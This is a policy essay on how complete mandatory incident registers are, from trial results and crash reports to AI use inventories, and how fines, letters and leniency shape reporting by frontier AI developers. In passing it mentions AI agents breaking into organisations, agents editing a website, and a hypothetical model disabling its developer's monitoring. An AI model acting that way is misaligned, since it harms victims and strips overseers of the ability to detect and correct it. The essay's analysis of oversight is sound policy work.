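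People may buy sensors because a nearby plant is already getting worse or better, which would distort this comparison. Nguyen therefore also looked at sensors that people bought after wildfire smoke, which gives them a reason unrelated to the plant. Reported leaks fell near those sensors too.

The fall in reported leaks could mean less pollution or less reporting. Government inspectors visited plants more often after a sensor appeared nearby, which could have led to real repairs. But the fall was larger at plants that used cruder methods to estimate their leaks. Nguyen takes this to mean that sensors help most where a plant's own oversight is weak. However, a plant that relies on emission factors will report the same leaks whether or not it tightens its valves. Its figure can fall because it removes equipment or produces less, which would be a real improvement, or because it switches to a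 more favourable estimate.

Sensor readings can't settle this, because the sensors detect particles and not gases such as benzene. The sensors could even have made reporting more honest. Plants often underestimate their leaks, so more honest reporting would tend to raise the reported figures, and the true fall in pollution could be larger than 6.4%. Telling these possibilities apart would require measuring the chemicals themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton found mismatches between reported drops and EPA monitor readings, which gives some reason for caution.

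### Who else might see an AI incident

An organisation that an AI agent breaks into can itself report the incident, as Hugging Face did. But victims may not notice the break-in, as happened with two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure, or may not know whose model was responsible. If Hugging Face had reported early to California, it could not have said which developer to ask.

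Press-based collections cover a much wider range of harm. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began work on in 2018. His examples of harm include a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide and fake faces that criminals used to get past financial identity checks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that collects incidents from news articles.

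The count of arrest-related deaths suggests that such collections will include most dramatic cases, such as deaths and large frauds, but far fewer mundane ones. They probably cover mundane harm even less completely than the press covers accidental deaths during arrests. A death leaves a body and a certificate, but someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects may never learn that an AI was involved, and so never tell a journalist.

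McGregor hoped that companies and governments would add their own records, but they have added fewer than he wanted. He thinks companies hold back partly because people who sue them could obtain a detailed written account of what went wrong. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes without being called incidents. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because they have long shared information about software vulnerabilities. That would bring in more reports of break-ins, but not reports of harm that involves no security breach.

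Members of the public, as well as developers, can confidentially report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office, Cal OES, through its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The two researchers who found agents' edits on a German website could have reported them there. But members of the public will rarely know whether an event meets the legal definition, especially if that depends on whether a model deceived its developer. Because the reports are confidential, only the state can compare them with what developers submit.

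Employees can reveal things no outsider could see, as some of Reuters' sources did about OpenAI, but an incident that only two or three employees know about may well stay secret.

| Second source | Likely to reveal | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Break-ins and damage that they notice | Intrusions that change nothing, and the identity of the developer |
| Press-based collections | Deaths, lawsuits and striking failures | Small or widely spread harm, and anything that never becomes public |
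| Public reports to California | Strange behaviour on the open internet | Events that only someone inside the company could recognise |
| Whistleblowers | Internal incidents that many employees know about | Incidents that nobody noticed or that very few people know about |

The largest gap is events inside a company that harm no outsider. If a model switches off its developer's monitoring for an afternoon and does nothing else, outsiders have no way to see it. The public would learn of it only if someone at the company noticed and an employee revealed it. Yet the deception category in the three state laws might cover this kind of near miss.

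An auditor who opens some of the developer's logs at random could find such events, but the developer must not know in advance which weeks the auditor will examine. Otherwise, it could save its riskiest tests for other weeks.

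## Fines, warning letters, publicity and protection for those who report

A regulator that discovers a missing report still has to get the company to file it. It can fine the company, send it a letter, embarrass it in public or promise leniency if it comes forward. Researchers have tested a reminder email in a randomised trial, but most of the other figures only compare reporting before and after someone acted, so part of any improvement might have happened anyway.

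### Fines on paper and fines imposed

In the early years of the toxics inventory, a company that filed nothing had little reason to worry about a penalty. By March 1990, according to Peach, the EPA's regional offices had found 403 nonreporters but had issued only 209 civil complaints and resolved 68 of them. Those 68 amounted to less than 1% of the 10,000 or more missing facilities. If managers put their chance of a penalty at 68 in 10,000, the fine would have to be about 146 times what they would lose by reporting to make reporting worthwhile. Several regional offices did not screen properly for nonreporters. The law also gave the EPA no explicit power to inspect facilities for nonreporting, so it had to rely on other environmental laws.

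The gap is wider still for clinical trials. The FDA first sends a sponsor a preliminary notice, which asks it to fix the problem within 30 days. If the results are still missing, the FDA can send a formal notice, and 30 days later it can start to fine the sponsor more than $10,000 a day, or over $3.6 million a year, for a single trial. Long and Fox's *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007* estimates that the government could have imposed more than $45 billion in fines by March 2023. *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, a report by UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, gives a later estimate of $62 billion.

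The FDA has collected no fines under the ClinicalTrials.gov reporting rules. As of July 2026, its ClinicalTrials.gov enforcement page listed eight formal notices since April 2021 and no penalties. In October 2026, the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The FDA's limited enforcement is partly a choice. UAEM petitioned the agency in 2023 to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to impose fines where appropriate. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *Update on Enforcing Reporting Requirements for Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA declined to step up enforcement because it prefers voluntary compliance to legal action, which is slow and expensive. UAEM replies that the FDA complains of limited resources but has never asked Congress for more money to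 enforce these rules.

The first formal notice, sent to one company in April 2021, seems to have had little effect on other sponsors. Long and Fox, who work for a company that serves the drug industry, found that sponsors reported 40.7% of trials on time before the notice and 42.3% after. With almost 14,000 trials in the data, the difference is statistically significant but tiny. Two similar comparisons in their data show a rise of half a percentage point and a fall of one point, and the rate for 2022 was 37.5%, the lowest they give for any year.

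US law requires carmakers to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about claims that their vehicles killed or injured someone. In January 2015 the agency fined Honda $70 million, half of it for failing to report 1,729 such claims over 11 years and half for other missing reports. Each half was the legal maximum at the time. Honda blamed errors in data entry and computer code, along with a misreading of the rules, and agreed to outside audits of its reporting.

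The audits may well have made Honda's later reports more complete, but nobody has published a measurement that would show it. Counting Honda's reports would not be enough, because the number of claims also changes from year to year. Some evidence also suggests there was no strong effect on competitors. Fiat Chrysler had been underreporting the same kind of claims for years, and the regulator, not the company, raised the discrepancy about six months after the Honda fine. Fiat Chrysler then paid $70 million too.

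### Letters and reminders

In its preliminary notices, the FDA threatens fines that it has never imposed, yet most sponsors who receive a notice file their results. For *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) obtained all 57 preliminary notices about missing results that the agency sent between 2013 and April 2021. More than 90% of the recipients had filed by August 2021. Half of those who filed did so within 22 days, according to *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021). The first three sponsors to get a formal notice all filed within a month.

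There was no comparison group, so some of these sponsors might have filed without a letter. The randomised trial gives an idea of how many. In *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*, Maruani and colleagues (2014) studied 379 trials that seemed to be missing results. They emailed the people responsible for 190 of them a survey that mentioned the legal requirement and the possible penalties. After three months, 19% of the emailed group had posted results, compared with 13% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After six months, the figures were 24% and 14%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

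These percentages understate how well the email worked. Maruani and colleagues later found that 48 of the 379 trials did not belong in the study. Without them, trials in the emailed group were about four times as likely as those in the other group to have posted results after six months. That ratio is consistent with all 48 having been counted as posted, which would leave 20 of 164 trials with posted results in the emailed group and 5 of 167 in the other. The table uses these recalculated figures.

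| What the sponsor received | Share that filed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | Six months |
| An email from researchers | 12% | Six months |
| A preliminary notice from the FDA | Over 90%, about half of them within 22 days | From a few months to eight years |
| A formal notice from the FDA (three sponsors) | 100% | One month |

The FDA did not choose the recipients of its preliminary notices at random, and it may have picked sponsors who were easy to reach. Ramachandran told Craven she could see no clear reason why it had chosen these trials. Almost half of the recipients filed in about three weeks, while sponsors who hear nothing file at a rate of 3% in six months. Selection alone can't easily explain that whole difference, so the notices probably caused most of the recipients' reports.

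The decision formula helps explain why a letter can work without a credible fine. A sponsor may think that nobody at the FDA will ever look at its trial until a letter shows that somebody has. The chance of a penalty then rises from almost nothing to something a lawyer has to take seriously. Filing overdue results also usually costs much less than arguing about them.

Letters also help sponsors who weren't hiding anything. FDA commissioner Marty Makary has said that companies suppress unfavourable results "far too often". Lawyers who advise such companies disagree. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) attributes most failures to report to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. That explanation suits the lawyers' clients, but it fits how quickly sponsors replied to the letters.

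A friendlier approach in Berlin achieved almost nothing. In *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025) sent 92 investigators at a university hospital report cards on their trials, 155 in all, with instructions for fixing whatever was missing. Most survey respondents liked the accompanying information sheet, but in the following year investigators posted results for only one trial. The trials had ended at least four years earlier, so many of the investigators had presumably moved on to other work, and the report cards carried no threat from a regulator that might have made reporting a priority.

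The FDA's letters could improve the register a great deal, but the agency has sent too few so far. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary notices from 2013 to April 2026. In February 2024, 20,855 trials covered by the law were due to report results, and 4,720 of them had not. If 90% of the notices' recipients filed, about 209 trials would gain results, raising the share with results by only one percentage point. The agency also sent none of its first 57 notices to government bodies, although the National Institutes of Health was responsible for many of the trials with missing results.

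In a much larger effort in March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials (FDA 2026). Its analysis found that 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the law had no reported results. These messages are a step below a preliminary notice, so their effect may be closer to that of the researchers' email. If 12% of the trials reported results, that would add about 360 trials, while 90% would add about 2,700. The FDA could have measured the effect by sending a randomly chosen half of the messages three months later. Because it sent them all on the same day, any rise in reporting will give only another before-and-after comparison.

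### Public trackers and a summons from Parliament

When a regulator sends few warning letters, others can still apply pressure. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* names every American trial with overdue results, ranks the sponsors and totals the fines the government has not collected. Anyone can look up a hospital and see how many days late its results are.

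On its own, this publicity has had no obvious effect on punctuality. The tracker was already running in 2018, but the share of trials reporting on time was still 39.5% among the 8,863 due by January 2021, according to DeVito and Goldacre's *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*. They found that 68.8% had reported at some point, a figure that reached 77.4% by February 2024. That rise could have happened without any sponsor changing its habits, because a growing share of the trials on the list had been due for years, and trials that have had longer to report are more likely to have done so.

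British universities reacted very differently when politicians used a similar tracker. In January 2019 the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies. He told them to post their missing results on the European trial register by the summer, and warned that the committee would summon those that didn't to a public hearing to explain themselves. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 major universities before and after the letter. The last three rows of the table add up the paper's figures for individual universities.

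| | October 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the universities' reporting rates | 29% | 91% |
| Trials due to have results | 232 | 796 |
| Trials with results | 119 | 737 |
| Share of all due trials with results | 51% | 93% |

The increase from 29% to 91% exaggerates the change because it gives a university with one due trial the same weight as Dundee, which had 61. If we count trials instead of universities, the share rose from 51% to 93%. But the 51% is probably too high, because the tracker only counts a trial as due if the university has marked it as completed. The number of due trials more than tripled in under three years, partly because more trials finished, but universities also seem to have updated old entries. The number of trials with results rose more than sixfold, which is stronger evidence that reporting improved.

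The change was also slower than the campaigners' accounts suggest. TranspariMED's *Why British universities are now racing to post their clinical trial results* (2019) called the letter "a complete game changer" and reported that King's College London went from 18% to 93% in half a year. Keestra and colleagues give King's 50% in October 2018, based on only 12 due trials, so the baseline depends heavily on the date. Almost eight months after the letters, the committee's chair, Norman Lamb, complained of "only a modest improvement" and said that two-thirds compliance was not enough (TranspariMED, 2019). Much of the rise must have come later, after universities learned that the committee would keep checking.

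Other factors may also have contributed in Britain during those years, including pressure from campaign groups, and a member of one of those groups co-wrote the study. Two comparisons still suggest that the committee made a large difference. The average rate was about 28% at 26 major European research institutions, none of which had received a letter from such a committee. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a register the letter did not mention, only 10.2% of UK universities' trials had results in October 2020. British law did not require results there, so the two registers aren't equivalent, but a general shift towards openness should have increased reporting on both.

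That second comparison also shows a risk of relying on publicity, because the universities fixed exactly what the committee was counting. Only six of the 20 had adopted policies that met all the international standards in the study, so the improvement might not last once politicians lose interest. The committee had an advantage over the American tracker because it could set a date and summon the people responsible. Britain's Health Research Authority has since had more modest success by following up with sponsors directly. Its *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* reports that this raised the share of sponsors answering its questions about 2023 trials from 68% to 76%.

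Warning letters and trackers both work only if an outsider can see that a report is missing. An outsider can see this for a registered trial, because its entry shows no results, but an unreported AI incident has no entry to check. California could write to every frontier developer to ask about unreported incidents, but a developer hiding one would know that the state could not name it.

### Leniency for those who come forward

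When outsiders cannot see the event at all, a regulator may have to make it safer to report. Aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send accounts of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces aviation rules. NASA removes the names before sharing what it has learned, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them.

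The protection also extends to violations the FAA learns about in some other way. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, air traffic control notices, and the pilot has already sent NASA a report. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it normally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This applies only if the pilot reported within 10 days, did not break the rules deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

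The EPA makes a similar offer to companies. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation, discloses it within 21 days and repairs the damage can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company didn't find the violation through systematic checks, that part is reduced by 75% instead. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

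The conditions attached to leniency answer much of the concern that it excuses violations and that companies will take less care if they know confessing brings a lighter penalty. A reckless pilot gets no protection, and a factory that saved $300,000 by not buying a filter still has to hand over the $300,000. The regulator gives up only the extra punishment, and it often gives up less than it seems to, since it would never have found many of these violations on its own. The objection to leniency is strongest when the regulator was about to discover the violation anyway, which is why the EPA excludes violations that its inspectors found first.

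It is less clear how much these programmes add to what regulators know. NASA receives many reports, but nobody knows how many mistakes pilots make, so the share that gets reported is unknown. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that disclosed violations under the EPA's policy with facilities that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The study was not an experiment, but it suggests that leniency works better alongside enforcement than as a replacement for it, since a reduced fine gives a company no reason to disclose if it never expects an inspection.

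Aviation's protections for those who report don't cover accidents, while three of the four categories of critical safety incident for AI require actual harm. A legislature that copied the aviation model would therefore protect developers mainly when they report near misses, most of which the state laws don't require them to report.

### When fines bring in too many reports

Raising fines for failing to report can make the reports less useful. Banks, for example, must report customers' transactions that look like money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that very large fines for missing a launderer lead banks to report transactions they don't find suspicious. The government then receives so many reports that it can no longer tell which ones matter.

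Suppose a report costs a bank $500 in staff time, and the authorities catch one in ten of the launderers it fails to report. If the bank is fined $100,000 for each one caught, a report is worth filing when the bank thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the customer is laundering money. If the fine is $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.05%, which may be low enough to include a dentist who sold a boat for cash.

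The register with the higher fine is more complete, since it contains more of the real launderers, but it is worse for the investigators who have to find them. Takáts suggests lowering fines or, more surprisingly, charging banks a fee for each report so that they think before sending one.

Frontier developers are less likely to flood a register with reports as long as reporting an incident costs them far more than $500. The risk grows if a state makes reporting easy and confidential, as it should for other reasons, and then adds a very large fine for failing to report. A company that runs millions of AI agents could then report thousands of strange but harmless episodes every month and leave officials to sort through them.

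### The penalties in the AI laws

The fines in the American AI laws are all far from enormous. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under the law if they don't. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

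From January 2027, a developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois can break three laws by hiding one incident. In the earlier example, where disclosure costs $5 million, California's fine alone makes reporting cheaper than hiding the incident only if the chance of being found out exceeds 83%. Adding New York's fine lowers that threshold to 71% for a first violation and 56% for a later one. A penalty in Illinois would lower it further, but it would still be higher than the chance of detection for a company that keeps its secret well.

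These percentages also assume that the state always imposes the maximum fine on a developer it catches, which the FDA's record suggests is unlikely. If California's attorney general sues in only half the cases and wins the maximum each time, the chance of discovery has to exceed 91%. Winning could be difficult too, because the state must show when the developer discovered the incident.

The European Commission can impose much larger fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If disclosure costs €5 million, reporting pays once the chance of being caught and fined the maximum exceeds 0.8%. But no company will expect the maximum for one late report. If it expects to pay €12 million on average when caught, the chance has to exceed 29%, still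 far lower than in California.

Confidential reporting, which California already has, can encourage disclosure more than a larger fine. In the earlier example, where a confidential report costs the developer $500,000, reporting is cheaper than staying silent once the chance of discovery exceeds about 8%. When reports are public, that threshold is 83%, and doubling the fine lowers it only to 71%. The law also lets a developer amend its report as it learns more, so it can report before it has all the facts.

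But confidentiality doesn't protect a developer from the state, only from its customers. The attorney general, who enforces the law, may share incident reports with the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The reporting rules contain no promise of leniency for developers that report. This could matter if an incident reveals a second violation, such as a developer ignoring its own published safety rules, for which California can also fine it up to $1 million.

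Suppose disclosure again costs $5 million and the state would impose both fines. A developer that reports pays $6 million, while one that stays silent and gets caught pays $7 million. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds 86%. If the state waived the fine for the second violation whenever a developer reported it promptly, that threshold would fall to 71%, the same as in the example with New York's fine added. The waiver would cost the state at most $1 million per report, and only when it had learned about the incident.

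## How complete existing AI registers and crash reports are

Government agencies, employers and carmakers have some AI disclosure duties that are older than the state laws on frontier developers, and auditors and researchers have had time to check a few of these duties. They often can't tell how many entries there should be, so their checks show where entries go missing more often than how many are missing.

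### The US government's list of its own AI

An executive order of December 2020 requires US federal agencies to list their uses of AI each year, and Congress later made this law. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for the lists of up to 220 agencies in late 2022. Nearly half had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise and staff, along with vague instructions. They recommend specifying which agencies must comply, what counts as AI and how to interpret an agency's failure to respond.

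The White House budget office (OMB) has since dealt with part of this. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency that uses no AI to notify OMB and post a statement on its website. An agency with neither a list nor a statement has therefore clearly failed to report. Without that rule, it would look the same as an agency with nothing to declare.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies' lists of their AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies reported 1,241 current or planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 provided all the required details. GAO compared the entries with the instructions but did not search the agencies for unlisted AI, so the missing details don't show that the other 15 left uses out.

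The lists also contained entries that did not belong. Nine agencies together included 277 research projects that the rules excluded, or 22% of all entries. The State Department later removed 15 uses because they were not AI. As with OSHA's injury logs, wrongly included entries can hide omissions. If agencies had also left out 277 uses that did belong, the total would have looked right even though more than a fifth of the entries were wrong.

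### Why the federal count rose so fast

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise and 41 agencies. The lower growth rate follows from a higher 2024 total, which PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives as 2,133. The figure of 1,757 probably dates from before some agencies had sent in their lists. If so, late reports alone explain the difference between the two growth rates.

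Even the 69% may overstate how much AI use grew. Brookings attributes some of the increase to clearer instructions, and nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025. If the inventory had included half of all reportable uses in 2024 and 70% in 2025, the true number would have grown by only 21%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but better reporting could account for a large part of the reported growth. Many of the listed uses are not in operation yet. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half.

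The inventory also has large gaps in scope. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit a list, and other agencies can leave out most research. Agencies can also report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents or writing code with AI. If 10,000 employees in different offices draft letters with a chatbot, that can be a single entry. This is sensible because listing each use separately wouldn't be helpful, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. Brookings notes that the inventory also leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

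Agencies must provide more details about "high-impact" uses, including whether they tested the system and whether people can appeal its decisions. In 2025 this category covered only AI that was "the principal basis" for an outcome, whereas its 2024 equivalent covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" one. Brookings matched over 1,000 uses across the two years and found 175 that stayed in the category and 32 that dropped out. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of them, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

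Some of these systems may be doing the same work as before, like the Massachusetts plants that kept polluting after they dropped below the reporting threshold. An official who looks at an AI system's ranking before signing a decision can argue that the ranking was only one factor. However, eight uses moved into the high-impact category, and the total there rose from 351 to 445, so agencies did not use the new wording to empty it.

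Agencies' incomplete entries are the bigger problem. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. Someone worried about a particular system may therefore find it in the inventory but not learn whether anyone tested it.

### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote. They must commission a yearly audit of the software for racial and gender bias, post the results on their website, and notify applicants that they use the software.

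For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour per employer looking for audits and notices, as a determined job applicant might. Among 391 employers, the researchers found 18 with an audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

Most employers haven't posted an audit, but they aren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider can't see how much weight a hiring manager gives to a score.

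The compliance rate could therefore be almost anything. If 5% of the 267 employers used software that the law covers, nearly all of those had posted an audit. If 20% did, about 53 audits were due and 26% of them had been posted. If 60% did, 9% of the audits due had been posted. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which a missing audit doesn't show that anyone broke the law. When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had decided not to use it for jobs in New York. That company complied with the law and may have done more for its New York applicants than an audit would have.

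Some employers seem to have withheld audits they had paid for. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that they had clients whose software was covered but who declined to post the results. Those clients had reason to decline, because posting a poor result could help someone sue. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, regulators may become suspicious if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. If software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 75%, which is below that threshold.

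The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year. Suppose posting a bad audit would cost an employer $2 million in legal trouble, and being caught withholding it would cost the same $2 million plus a year's maximum fine, about $2.55 million in all. Posting then makes financial sense only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 79% ($2 million divided by $2.55 million). Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%, which fits the suspicion that employers withheld bad audits. But this isn't strong evidence, because the ratios came from just 13 different reports, and the nine low ones could involve several of the tools.

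The city's own checks were weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the law's first two years by the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor. The city department that enforces the law had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

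The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants would also have to suspect that software had influenced a decision before they thought to call. The department has agreed to route complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software. The interviews and demonstrations matter most here, because they could reveal whether an employer that posted no audit should have posted one, which rereading the 32 posted audits could not.

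### Public registers in New York, Britain and the EU

New York City's agencies also report their own algorithms every year. A 2026 state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest report listed a record number of tools. This doesn't answer the criticism, since agencies could be reporting better, using more AI or both.

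In February 2024, the British government told its central departments that, as a matter of policy rather than law, they must publish records of algorithms that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Nobody can measure how complete the register is without knowing how many algorithms qualify. But 33 is a small number for an entire government, and the most likely explanation is that departments had not yet filed their records.

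The completeness of the EU's database of high-risk AI systems can't be judged yet, because the rules for stand-alone systems will not apply until December 2, 2027. Parts of the database will never be open to the public. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, police, migration and border agencies register their systems in a restricted section, and systems that run critical infrastructure go into national registers. The Act also lets a company decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is on the list of sensitive uses, but as adopted it required the company to register that decision. New York has no similar requirement, so there is no record when an employer decides that the hiring law doesn't apply to it.

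The EU already runs a far larger database under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must submit an entry with reasons when they remove or restrict a user's content. They must also publish regular reports with moderation totals, which researchers can compare with the database. A mismatch would show that at least one is wrong, but matching figures could still leave out the same decisions, since both come from the same company.

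### Crash reports for automated driving

The longest-running compulsory inventory of AI incidents in the United States covers cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving the fully automated systems in robotaxis or driver assistance that steers and brakes while a person supervises, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

A crash counts if the driver assistance or automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The rule is clever because a company can check it against the car's data, and because it still counts crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact. For driver assistance, the original order covered only crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, an airbag went off or a vehicle had to be towed. For automated systems, it also covered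 minor crashes.

A carmaker can report a crash only if it finds out about it. In the first data NHTSA released, which ran until mid-May 2022, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of them (70%) were in Teslas. Tesla's cars send it crash data over the mobile network. Other carmakers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains or makes a claim, and they may never learn that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warned readers not to use the figures to compare manufacturers.

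As with injury logs, a company that learns of more of its crashes looks worse. A carmaker that learns of 90% of its crashes appears six times as dangerous as one that has just as many crashes but learns of 15%, even if both report every crash they know about. The figures also omit how many miles cars drove with the system on, so even complete crash reporting would not give a crash rate.

Data from connected cars also misses crashes. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags go off in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. Many of the other 82% would have been too minor to report under the order, but some could still be serious, because a car can kill a pedestrian without its airbag going off.

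Reports have also arrived late. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports several months after the crashes. They were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The best-known reporting failure involved a crash that was in the inventory. On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. The report would look complete in a simple count of crashes, yet it lacked the fact that mattered most for safety. The dragging pointed to a failure to detect a person underneath the car, which is a different problem from failing to brake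 in time.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and, two months later, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. These penalties were small next to its other losses. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented its cars' safety, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Other companies might reasonably conclude that hiding a bad crash is dangerous. But this crash happened on a public street, the victim survived, and the car's cameras recorded it. A developer whose model misbehaves inside its own data centre faces much less risk of discovery.

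In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. A crash with driver assistance no longer had to be reported just because a vehicle needed towing, and minor crashes of automated vehicles had to be reported only if they caused at least $1,000 of damage. The change reduces paperwork for minor crashes, but it also means that reported crashes could fall after June 2025 even if cars became no safer, just as recorded injuries fell after OSHA narrowed its definitions in 2002. Researchers studying the trend would need to exclude crashes that only the old rules covered, which is possible only where the earlier reports contain enough detail.

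### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Outsiders can check whether a developer does this more easily than they can check whether it reports incidents, because they can compare its promises with what it publishes about each model.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI undertook to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had published no tiers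 for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, OpenAI should have published 12 tiers, four for each release.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the older framework and put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. This answer is fair for cyberattacks, since readers got a serious warning under a different label, but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. Readers would be no better informed, but the legal question would then be whether the framework promised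 publication or only an assessment.

OpenAI and the Midas Project had already clashed in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the model's high rating for cyber risk should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the Midas Project's interpretation wrong but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own rules has little reason to make them precise, because it can later interpret any ambiguity in its favour. New York's employers have a similar advantage when they decide how much weight their software carries.

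Whether developers report incidents is even harder to establish. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. She also said that when the law passed, none of the companies had met its thresholds for reporting an incident. Her remarks aren't evidence that developers broke the law, since a developer with no qualifying incident didn't have to report anything. But outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that reported nothing had no qualifying incident or failed to report one.

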